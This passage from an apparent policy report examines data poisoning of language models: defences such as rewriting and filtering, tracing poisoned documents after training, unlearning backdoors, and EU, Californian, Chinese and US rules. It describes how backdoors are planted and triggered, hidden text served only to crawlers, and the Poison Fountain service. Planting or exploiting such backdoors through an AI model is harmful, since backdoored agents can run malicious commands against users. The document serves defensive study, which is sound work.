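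This result is promising for a chatbot that answers medical questions, but the check was run on what models wrote, not on the text they trained on. The 81.3% would also fall sharply in a web corpus, where harmful medical text is much rarer than in the test. A reference can show that "take with wine" is bad advice for a drug that reacts with alcohol, but it is less useful when the pharmacist's page changes from "take with milk" to "take with food", which may well be a correction. New research is often missing from the reference, and most subjects have no comparable database.

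A medical fact check would be worthwhile even if it couldn't distinguish malice from error. Many people publish false medical advice in good faith, and a developer has reason to exclude that from training data too.

The same study also showed that an attacker could hide a false article in a page's code, where a crawler would copy it but a reader wouldn't see it. This trick is easier to detect, because a pipeline could discard any text that a browser doesn't display, without checking whether it is true. The rule would lose some good material, because some legitimate pages hide text until a reader clicks on it.

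### Rewriting every document

A developer can also have a language model rewrite all the text, without first looking for poison, and hope that the poison doesn't survive. Graf and colleagues tested this and found that rewriting removed gibberish much better than false claims. They also planted harmful answers, each attached to a meaningless trigger. The answers survived in 70.0% of cases and the trigger in only 6.7%, so rewriting broke most of the backdoors but left much of the harmful text in the corpus.

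*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tested paraphrasing as a defence against poisoned fine-tuning data, using five kinds of backdoor and four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. With no defence, the trigger produced harmful behaviour in the trained models 74.6% of the time on average. Plain paraphrasing reduced this to 41.0%. Also showing the rewriting model a few similar, harmless examples for each document reduced it to 30.7%. In a timed comparison, this method made the whole process take 38.5% longer.

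That is a large improvement with a modest drawback, but a backdoor that works almost a third of the time is still dangerous. The paper also includes a proof that adding harmless examples always makes a harmless rewrite more likely. The proof doesn't quantify the increase, so the experiments are the better guide.

Rewriting also needs its own signed processing record, which should name the model that did it. That model adds a risk, because anyone who tampered with it could affect every document in the corpus.

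### Clues outside the text

It is often easier to tell where a passage came from than whether it is true. Graf and colleagues suggest that pipelines either remove readers' comments or filter them separately from the article above them. This looks feasible, since 85.2% of the pages with comments in their count used WordPress, a common publishing system. Removing all comments would prevent poisoning through comments completely, but it would also lose a great deal of honest discussion. Separate filtering would at least stop a bad comment from being accepted because the article above it scored well.

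Public announcements can also help identify poison. All three addresses whose output Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl had appeared in Reddit posts, so an AI developer who read those posts could have excluded the addresses by name. Poison Fountain's developer is especially easy to follow because he or she runs a Reddit forum about the service, wrote more than half of its posts and announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026. Anyone can also download samples from the public server and train a detector on them, though each new version could make the detector less reliable.

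A blocklist works less well when other website owners forward crawlers to Poison Fountain, because the poisoned text then comes from an ordinary site that may not be on any list. Fetching the same page as an ordinary reader could expose the forwarding. The announcements also reveal only people who want publicity, and someone planting a backdoor has every reason to keep quiet. Activists have a reason to advertise because they need other site owners to join in and may hope to deter AI companies from crawling.

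## Can poisoned data be traced and withdrawn after training?

A developer can find a known piece of poison in its own training data within seconds, and can train a model to ignore a known trigger with fairly little compute. Finding poison without already knowing its content or trigger is much harder, and nobody today could list every model that was trained on a given web page.

A drug maker prints a lot number on every package, so it can tell shops exactly which ones to send back. The equivalent for a model would take four steps:

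1. Notice that the model misbehaves.
2. Find the documents responsible.
3. Find every corpus and every model that used them.
4. Remove their effect from those models.

Poisoned documents have no equivalent of a drug's lot number, because only the attacker knows which ones belong together. Drug recalls can also be imprecise, as when McNeil withdrew every Tylenol capsule in the country, but shops can still take the bottles off the shelf. Removing a document's effect from a trained model is harder, because training spreads that effect across the model's parameters.

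### Noticing the misbehaviour

A developer's tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the first sign of a backdoor will probably be a user's complaint or an alarm from software that checks an agent's commands before running them.

One trigger Hu and colleagues used was any file path containing the name of a particular AI company. People at that company could set it off by accident during ordinary work, so it is more dangerous than a rare string of symbols, but they are also more likely to notice it. Anyone who does should save the exact input and output, because most tracing methods start from them.

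### Searching for the exact words

The simplest way to find the documents is to search the corpus for the words the model produced. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for open models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool relies on an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For a corpus of just "take with milk" and "take with food", the index would be:

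- food
- milk
- take with food
- take with milk
- with food
- with milk

To find "with milk", the computer checks the middle entry of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Even with 4.6 trillion entries, this takes about 42 steps.

OLMoTrace finds passages in a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and lists up to ten training documents that contain each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. For most crawled documents, OLMoTrace also shows the original web addresses that would be needed for a recall. The system runs on one computer with 40 terabytes of disk, so an AI company could easily afford its own.

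A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn, and only someone with the full training data can run the search. But exact search should work well against some backdoors. The poisoned documents that Hu and colleagues wrote included changelogs, forum answers and manuals on thousands of topics, but all had to contain the web address from which the harmful command fetched its program, so searching for that address would find them. In the 250-document experiments, the model's output was random gibberish, so an investigator would have to search for the trigger phrase instead.

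### Text that is new on every request

Tracing a poisoned page by its hash fails when the server generates a new page for every visitor, as Poison Fountain and the maze programs do. Suppose one crawler receives "take with wine" and another receives "wine helps it work". The hash of the first page matches nothing in the second crawler's corpus, and an investigator who revisits the address gets a third version. A recall notice that listed the hash would identify only the corpora that contain that exact copy.

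Exact search doesn't solve this, because the copies may share no long passage. Even small changes can make it fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupted the match, and for passages of more than 15 tokens, the tool ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did.

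The address and time of capture are more useful for tracing poisoned data than the text. A developer who knows that a server produces poison can remove everything that came from it, although this fails if other site owners secretly forward crawlers there. An attacker who wants one particular behaviour has to keep something constant that a developer can search for, such as the web address in the command. Poison Fountain's mistakes have no such constant, so they are harder to trace.

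### Estimating which documents mattered

Influence methods look for documents that pushed the model towards the bad answer, whatever their wording. They try to estimate how the model would change if the developer retrained it without a given document.

Imagine a model with only two parameters. To make the harmful answer more likely, training would have to move them in the direction (3, 1). Document A pushes them in the direction (2, 1) and document B in the direction (−1, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives each document's score:

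- A: 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7
- B: 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1

A gets the higher score because it pushes the model towards the harmful answer. Real methods do this for millions or billions of parameters, and most also correct for how sensitive the model is to a change in each direction.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores identify the text a model learnt from. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm that the models had learnt it from those sentences. Then they checked whether three influence methods ranked the same sentences highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact.

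Results for larger models are no better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact ranked among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30–55% of cases. They also cite Chang and colleagues, whose influence method was worse than ordinary keyword search at finding documents that stated a fact.

The calculations also require a lot of computation. Sindlinger and colleagues scored samples of about 5 million sentences because scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU hours to check influence estimates by retraining.

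Backdoors are also hard to trace because poisoned documents work as a group. If an attacker has planted 500 documents and 250 are enough to install the backdoor, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing a document could therefore make it look harmless.

### Tracing an attack to its data

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by testing groups of examples. The method sorts the training data into clusters of examples that affect the model in similar ways. It then uses a quick form of unlearning to find the clusters the attack doesn't depend on, discards them, and repeats until only the suspected poison is left.

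Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples that Shan and colleagues' method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Influence functions scored below 69% on both measures in one image test, and the researchers stopped running them on a larger image dataset after 15 days of computing. They stress that a false match could lead to a false accusation, and that an investigator needs provenance records to trace a poisoned example to the person or security breach behind it.

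Later research extended tracing to other settings. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* is about identifying malicious participants when many parties train a model together without pooling their data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly 100% precision at finding poison in a set of 5,000 examples for fine-tuning a language model, though 5% of the examples were poisoned, a far larger share than in a typical web corpus.

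Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, trace dangerous code suggestions to the files used for fine-tuning. Their system, CodeTracer, works in three stages:

1. A language model describes what is unsafe about the suggestion, ignoring details such as variable names.
2. A search by similarity picks out the 500 training files most like the unsafe code.
3. The language model reads each of these files and judges whether it does the same unsafe thing.

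In the main tests, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while the 2022 method missed between 17% and 89%. Tracing one bad suggestion took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

In one test with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 clean files. The false-alarm rate rounds to zero, but because so few files were poisoned, about two thirds of the flagged files were clean, which would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. An attacker could also fabricate a complaint to get someone else's files removed, so Gao and colleagues suggest having a person review the reports.

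CodeTracer still worked with 8 million clean files, when about one file in 400,000 was poisoned. This approach therefore looks promising for web corpora, although poison would be ten times rarer at 250 documents in a billion. None of these studies traced a backdoor through a full web corpus.

### Proving what a model was trained on

A developer may not know that it trained a model on a poisoned document, or may choose not to disclose it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a training transcript that could show whether the document was used. The transcript would contain the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

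An inspector could check the transcript by repeating the entire training run, but that would cost about as much as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose cheaper checks:

- **Order of the data:** The developer has to shuffle the documents with a random number computed from all their hashes. Changing one document changes the whole order, which makes it very hard to invent a different dataset later that fits the finished model.
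- **Memory:** A model is usually best at predicting a piece of text just after training on it. The inspector tests a sample of the documents on several checkpoints to see whether this peak comes where the transcript says it should.
- **Repetition:** The inspector reruns a few suspicious stretches of training and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

The first two checks add about 1.3% to the compute used for training if the inspector samples 1% of the data. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter model, the checks detected transcripts that joined two unrelated training runs. They could also detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used in one stretch of training.

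But a dishonest developer could still hide a few documents. Choi and colleagues say that their checks can't yet detect small additions of data or inserted backdoors. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiments that Anthropic took part in totaled 420,000 tokens, so they would all have fitted into one of the 18,000 steps in Choi and colleagues' main training run, each of which used about 490,000 tokens.

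The inspector would also have to see confidential data and code, and the method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates some of its own data during training. A transcript is more useful to an honest developer, who could look up whether and when a model had seen a recalled document. Later systems such as Atlas, which keeps signed processing records, could extend that history back through the curation pipeline.

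### A page found to be poisoned two years later

Suppose Common Crawl copied the retired pharmacist's old website in December 2024, after a stranger had changed the advice to "take with wine", and a doctor notices the page in December 2026. One bad page would probably have little effect on a model, but suppose an investigator suspects that the stranger published 250. To find everyone affected, the investigator would need these records:

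| Record | Why the recall needs it | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| The page's address, capture time and hash | To identify the exact copy | Yes, in Common Crawl's index |
| A list of the stranger's other pages | To decide what to recall | No, the investigator has to reconstruct it |
| The address and capture time of each document in a corpus | To find the datasets that kept the page | Yes for some public datasets, such as FineWeb; outsiders can't check private ones |
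| Signed processing records | To follow the page through extraction, removal of duplicates and rewriting | Rarely |
| A list of everyone who has each dataset | To warn them | No, because people can download public datasets and pass on copies |
| The exact data behind each model | To find the affected models | Yes for a few fully open models; companies rarely publish it |
| A list of models built from each affected model | To find backdoors or false beliefs that they inherited | Only in part, since disclosure is mostly voluntary |
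| A list of everyone running a downloaded model | To get them to replace it | No |

The investigator could trace the page from Common Crawl into public datasets and a few open models. A public warning would be the only way to reach everyone else.

The warning should include the text, the address and the hash, because the hash is no use after extraction and a corpus may have kept a duplicate of the page under a different address. But if the pages contain a backdoor, publishing the trigger would tell attackers how to use it against every model that hasn't been fixed. It would make sense to warn the known developers privately first, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

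### Retraining without the poison

Retraining the model without the poisoned documents is the most reliable remedy, but only if the developer has found nearly all of them. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poison left in the data can plant the same trigger again. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments with 1% of the training data manipulated. Retraining did not remove the harm even when the researchers left out 80% of the manipulated examples.

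If an attacker plants 250 documents and the developer finds 80% of them, 50 remain. In experiments Anthropic took part in, 100 documents were too few to create a backdoor, so retraining without the documents found will probably remove it. If the attacker plants 2,000 and the developer again finds 80%, 400 remain, and the retrained model will probably have the backdoor too.

Going back to a checkpoint from before the poison saves very little. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the training data, the model will on average meet the first one after

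1 ÷ 251 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%

of its training. A developer could gamble on a later checkpoint, since the backdoors in those experiments appeared only after a model had seen roughly 100 poisoned documents or more. With 250 in total, that would be about 40% of the way through. But the later checkpoint might contain a backdoor too weak to notice, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen.

### Training the poison away

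Further training on clean data takes less compute, but the evidence from 2026 is discouraging. The file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in their largest model worked on 92.0% of test tasks after instruction tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. When they reduced the poison to 2,500 documents (0.0005% of the corpus) and used the weaker trigger, the agent still issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of tasks, though this result comes from a single training run.

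A developer who knows the trigger can do better by adding it to the clean data. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted backdoors in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary texts, leaving those texts otherwise unchanged, so that the model learnt to ignore the trigger. This usually took no more than 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what training from scratch takes. The same amount of training without the trigger left the backdoors intact.

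Removing one backdoor sometimes weakened others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Bouger and colleagues therefore suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors of their own and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's unknown backdoor as well.

This method removed other kinds of backdoors, but those that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived. The harmful command in the experiments by Hu and colleagues is also a fixed string, so it might well survive too.

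If a developer has the poisoned documents but doesn't know the trigger, it can try a general unlearning method, which aims to make the model behave as if it had never seen those documents. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such methods, giving them every poisoned example, which is more than a real investigator would probably have. None worked against all the attacks, and the researchers concluded that unlearning was not yet "ready for prime time". *MUBox* (2025) also found that results on image models varied widely with the type of attack.

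In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, one method removed a simple image backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster improved that method, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't directly check that a backdoor is gone.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can at least block the harmful behavior until it has a clean model. For an agent, Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what it can access, checking its commands before they run and asking a person to approve risky ones. This can stop a harmful command even if nobody has found the poisoned documents that caused it. But the company can't impose these controls on people who have downloaded the model and run it themselves.

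## What do laws and official standards require?

None of the main AI laws requires developers to check web-scraped training data against hashes, although some voluntary guidance recommends it. The European Union and China require records of where training data came from, and California requires a public summary. Regulators can ask for more detail than some of these records give, but the public usually can't tell from them whether a model was trained on a particular page. Breaking into a server to alter data is a crime in most countries, but publishing poisoned text on one's own website usually isn't. No court seems to have ruled on that kind of publishing.

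### Europe's duty to guard against poisoning

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mentions data poisoning by name in its rules for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants and some medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the security measures for these systems must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. The article doesn't mention hashes, signatures or any other method.

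Companies don't have to comply yet. The duty was due to start in August 2026 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool released in November 2027 for years without the duty applying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

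The Omnibus also lets some products meet Article 15's security requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on products that contain software. The manufacturer must still declare that the product provides the level of protection Article 15 requires, so the change mostly reduces paperwork.

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers of high-risk systems to have suitable practices for "data collection processes and the origin of data", and for steps such as labelling and cleaning. The data must also be free of errors "to the best extent possible". These rules start on the same delayed dates. They don't require a record for each document, but the Act does give national regulators access to the training data, so they could check it for poisoning. For most of the listed uses, the developer assesses its own compliance before selling the system.

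The duty also does not cover most web-scraped text. A company that builds a hiring tool usually starts from someone else's language model. The tool is high-risk, but the model's developer holds the web data and falls under a separate chapter of the Act.

### What developers of general-purpose models must disclose

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Under *Annex XI* (2024), a developer must document the "type and provenance" of its training data and how it cleaned and filtered that data. *Annex XII* requires the developer to give similar information to companies that build on the model, such as the maker of a hiring tool. Most openly released models are exempt from both requirements. Developers of the most powerful models must also secure the model and the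 computers it runs on, but the Act doesn't mention data poisoning in that context.

All developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, must publish a summary of their training data using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers have until 2 August 2027 to do this for models released before August 2025.

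An investigator might check the summary to find out whether a model learnt from the retired pharmacist's altered website. A developer that ran its own crawler must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. A small company need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A site with a few pages about medicines would probably not make either list.

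If the page came through a public dataset such as FineWeb, the developer doesn't have to list any domains. It has to name the dataset and link to it, but only if the dataset is "large", meaning more than 3% of all the public data of that type used for training. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be

0.03 × 10 trillion = 300 billion tokens.

A developer could leave a dataset of that size unnamed, even though it would be bigger than the entire training set of the largest model in the 250-document experiments. If the developer names the dataset, the investigator can look for the page in it. But the template doesn't require a version or a hash, and a developer who used only part of a dataset has to describe only in general terms how it chose that part.

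The template requires even less detail about licensed data. The developer states only whether it has any and whether it consists of text, pictures or something else. A section on removing illegal content covers material such as terrorist propaganda, but most poisoned text is legal. The summary does help with a recall in one respect, because a developer must name any model it has modified from someone else and any other company's general-purpose model whose output it has trained on.

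The European Commission designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and kept it general to protect trade secrets. It recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular site. The AI Office can fine a developer that fills in the template wrongly up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it will not check whether specific content was in the training data.

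### California's summary and the trade-secret objection

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes its central requirement, a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system available to the public in California. The summary must cover twelve topics. They include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, whether collection is continuing, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). The developer must also state whether it cleaned or modified the data. The law doesn't require the developer to list domains or publish hashes, and it doesn't assign any official to compare the summary with the data.

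xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect speech, property and due process. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by a policy group that supports the law, xAI argues that data it obtained from other people is now its own trade secret.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and CAIDP expected a ruling before the end of the year. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief filed in July, defends the law by arguing that AI companies control nearly all the information about how their systems work.

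xAI's trade-secret argument could matter more for tamper evidence than for AB 2013 itself. A published list of hashes would reveal more than a summary, because anyone with a copy of a page could test whether it was in the dataset. If the argument succeeded, a law requiring such a list would be harder to defend. A law could instead require only the root of a hash tree, which would be easier to defend because the root reveals nothing about individual pages.

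### China's tests for sources and records

China has the most detailed rules on records. Two national standards from the Standardization Administration of China took effect on 1 November 2025: *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) and *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Both are formally recommendations, but they carry more weight in practice because the safety requirements are meant to support the registration of AI services that could influence public opinion.

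The data specification requires a developer to record the web address of every site it collects from. The label on each sample must include the address of the sample or its page. The developer must also keep training batches separate and give them identifiers, so that the data stays traceable. An assessor checks the labels on at least 1,000 samples from each type of source. In a recall, someone allowed to see these records could use them to answer several of the questions.

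The safety requirements also cover lists of links, such as those in image datasets. Developers who download the linked content must treat it as data they collected themselves and keep collection records. These records wouldn't prevent someone from swapping a picture, because nobody has to compare the download with the original's hash. They would help show later who had downloaded the swapped picture.

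Most of the required tests check for "illegal and unhealthy" content, mainly material that is politically forbidden, obscene, discriminatory or in breach of someone's rights. A developer must test a sample from each source before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content fails. At the end, an assessor reads at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of them must be free of safety risks. Software then checks at least a tenth of all the data, and 98% must pass.

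These limits are far too loose to catch a backdoor. If 250 documents in a billion were poisoned, the assessor would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reading one of them. The software would check about 25 of the 250, but it looks for forbidden content, which a poisoned document might not contain.

Another rule requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, which would allow at most 100 sources for, say, Chinese text. The safety requirements count a single domain as a source, so the rule, read literally, would exclude any broad web crawl. Assessors presumably count a whole crawl as one source, in which case the rule does little to limit what one malicious site can contribute.

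The Standardization Administration of China addresses poisoning directly. Its data specification describes both general sabotage and backdoors, and recommends that developers look for poisoned data and remove or repair it, but this is optional in the assessment. Developers must assess whether their data is authentic, though the specification doesn't explain how. For fine-tuning data in a specialised field, they must look for invented or altered content. The safety requirements also require developers to inspect models regularly for backdoors, and suggest removing any they find by fine-tuning or unlearning, though neither method has worked reliably in experiments.

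CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's safety requirements. It doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, given how fast Chinese companies are competing to release models.

### American guidance on hashes and signatures

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners is the only one of these documents that deals at length with the attacks Carlini and colleagues described in 2023, which involve buying expired domains and timing Wikipedia edits. It recommends that curators attach a hash to every item and that downloaders discard any item that doesn't match its hash. It also recommends signatures that a future quantum computer couldn't forge, and advises organisations without the resources to examine web-crawled datasets not to use them until some "trust infrastructure" exists.

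The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, such as government agencies and defence contractors. These organisations can put pressure on their suppliers, and the NSA suggests that they ask for a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. The certificate is a weak assurance because it covers only known problems, so a supplier who never looked for poisoned data could sign it honestly.

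Some of the technical advice is also questionable. The guidance repeats the estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, but leaves out the researchers' caveat about bans and limits on editing. It also suggests that sudden, dramatic changes in a model's performance point to an attack, while slow changes point to ordinary changes in the data. That may help detect crude sabotage, but not a backdoor.

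The guidance refers readers to documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government. The most binding is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures that federal agencies must draw on. For systems where a breach would do at least moderate harm, agencies must use tools that detect unauthorised changes to information, but they decide which information to check. The catalogue also includes keeping provenance records, but that measure isn't in any of the standard sets that agencies have to start from.

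NIST's guidance on AI is voluntary. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework lists data poisoning as a common security concern and describes provenance records as an aid to accountability. SP 800-218A, a 2024 supplement on secure software development, recommends that developers check data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training, track its provenance when known, and record when it is unknown. NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks on AI recommends that dataset providers publish hashes so that downloaders can verify the data.

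### The rules side by side

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it require integrity checks? | Does it require provenance records? | Can an outsider verify compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Only measures against poisoning "where appropriate" | Yes, but not for each document | Regulators can, because they can get access to the data |
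| EU AI Act, documentation for general-purpose models | In force and enforceable | No | Yes, in general terms | Regulators can request it; companies building on the model get a version |
| EU AI Act, public summary | In force and enforceable; older models have until August 2027 | No | Only large public datasets and the top scraped domains | Anyone can read it, but only the parts about public datasets can be compared with the data |
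| California's AB 2013 | In force, with an appeal against it | No | Only a high-level summary | Anyone can read it, but not check it |
| China's two standards | In force, formally voluntary | No hashes; regular checks of models for backdoors | Yes, a web address for each sample and an identifier for each batch | Assessors can sample the data; the public can't |
| Guidance from the NSA and partners | Voluntary | Recommends hashes and signatures | Recommends a signed ledger | No, though customers can ask for certificates |
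| NIST documents | Voluntary, except for federal agencies | Agencies must check the information they select | Recommended | Only those who audit the agencies |

### Is poisoning a public corpus a crime?

Whether poisoning training data is illegal depends mainly on how the attacker inserts the poisoned data. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation. It also punishes anyone who knowingly sends information or code and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes any impairment to the integrity of data.

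Someone who broke into Common Crawl's storage and rewrote archived pages would very probably be guilty under both provisions. Intentional damage carries up to ten years in prison for a first offence if, for example, the victim loses at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating and restoring the data. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar maximum, and a 2013 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to alter other people's data "without right".

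The legal case is weaker against someone who posts comments or edits Wikipedia, because sites that accept comments or edits invite the public to write. In 2021 the US Supreme Court read the rule on unauthorised access narrowly, in a case about a police officer who had misused a database he was entitled to search. Breaking a website's terms of use is therefore probably not enough to violate the rule. A vandal who returns under a new name after Wikipedia has blocked him runs a greater legal risk, because Wikipedia has expressly withdrawn its permission.

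Someone can buy an expired domain and serve a different picture there. A hash would expose the swap, but the law on unauthorised access hardly covers it, because that law depends on whose computer the attacker entered, and the buyer doesn't enter anyone else's.

### False text on one's own website

A prosecutor could still argue that the owner of a poisoned website intentionally damages a model by sending it false data. Courts have accepted that a person can do unlawful damage without breaking in. In 2011 an American appeals court allowed a home builder to sue a union under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for flooding its phone and email systems. In 2006 England's High Court held that a company does not consent to millions of disruptive messages just because it accepts email. The British offence also covers acts intended to impair the "reliability" of data in a computer, which is close to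 a description of data poisoning.

The main difficulty is that a crawler requests the page, and the developer then filters the text and chooses to train on it. The link between publishing the page and damaging the model is therefore much less direct than in the email cases. A developer whose crawler ignored a site's request not to be crawled would have a particularly weak complaint. Intent would also be hard to prove against most publishers. It would be easier to prove against a project such as Poison Fountain, whose reported purpose is to sabotage models, than against a propagandist who can claim to be addressing human readers.

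A false statement isn't a crime in itself in the United States. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2012, when it struck down a law against lying about military medals. Governments have therefore had to use other laws to act against propaganda sites. In September 2024, the US Department of Justice used money-laundering and trademark law to seize 32 web domains, some of which imitated real newspapers, from a Russian campaign that involved the Social Design Agency. Prosecutors would have far fewer legal grounds to act against a propagandist who writes under a new name and pays for hosting legally.

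Fraud law fits better when the attacker wants money. The US wire fraud statute, which carries up to 20 years in prison, covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception over electronic networks. A company that filled the web with false claims so that chatbots recommended its worthless pills could be guilty, just as if it had deceived customers directly. Planted praise for one car maker over another is harder to call fraud if it is only opinion, although comments that pose as customer reviews may break a 2024 Federal Trade Commission rule. Fraud law generally doesn't cover an activist or government that wants to change a model's answers but not to take anyone's money.

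A backdoor aimed at software agents would be easier to prosecute, at least once it worked. If it made an agent download a malicious program, the attacker would have damaged the user's computer. Planting the backdoor might already count as an attempt.

The Federal Anti-Tampering Act avoids most of these questions for medicines because tampering is the offence itself. A prosecutor only has to show that the defendant recklessly put people in danger with extreme indifference to the risk, not that he entered anything without permission, made money or hurt anyone. Someone who buys a bottle legally, poisons it and puts it back on the shelf is guilty even if the shop finds it first. The maximum sentence is ten years if nobody is injured and life if somebody dies. Tainting a product to seriously injure a business is a separate offence, with a maximum of three years.

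The Act does not cover training data. It applies to food, drugs, medical devices, cosmetics and household goods that people use up, and training on a dataset does not use it up. Its wording would also be a poor fit for much of the poisoned content on the web. It could be stretched to cover a picture swapped on an expired domain, but hardly an article that the Pravda network wrote for its own site.

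## Who should bear the costs?

Companies that sell large models should pay for most of the protection, although others should do much of the work. A dataset maker could hash a whole monthly web crawl for perhaps $135, so it hardly matters who pays for it. The costly jobs are those that need people, such as setting up signatures on millions of websites or reading suspicious documents. Most of the people who could do these jobs earn nothing when somebody trains a model on their data.

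### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* explains liability with the example of a steam train whose sparks set fire to a farmer's crops. If the railway has to pay for the fires, it has a reason to prevent them. It may also decide that running trains is worth an occasional fire, pay the farmer and pass some of the cost on to its customers. Without liability, it could ignore the fires, because the farmer is a third party who has no dealings with the railway. Training data can also harm third parties, since crawlers impose costs on the sites they copy and a poisoned model can hurt people who had no part in making it.

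Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent them most cheaply. Suppose the farmer could prevent the fires by leaving a strip of land unplanted, which would cost him $10, while the railway would need a $100 device. The farmer should leave the strip, but the railway could still pay him the $10, since the party best placed to prevent the harm isn't always the one that should pay for it.

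An efficient rule can also leave a loss with the wrong person. Under the Hand formula, a test of carelessness in American law, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a $500,000 review would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 million disaster. The expected harm is $100,000, so a developer could skip the review without being careless, and the victims would bear the loss if the disaster happened. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* disputes that the law should treat this formula as its ideal. The objection seems right where the victims get no share of the money the developer saved.

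Protection against poisoning is also partly a public good, because people can benefit from it without paying. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian points out that this tempts each person to rely on the efforts of others. How much harm this does depends on how those efforts combine. Keeping poison off the web is a "weakest link" problem in Varian's terms, because an attacker can choose the least careful site. Common Crawl counted 33.1 million registered domains in its August 2026 crawl. If 99% of them took every precaution, an attacker would still have 331,000 to choose from.

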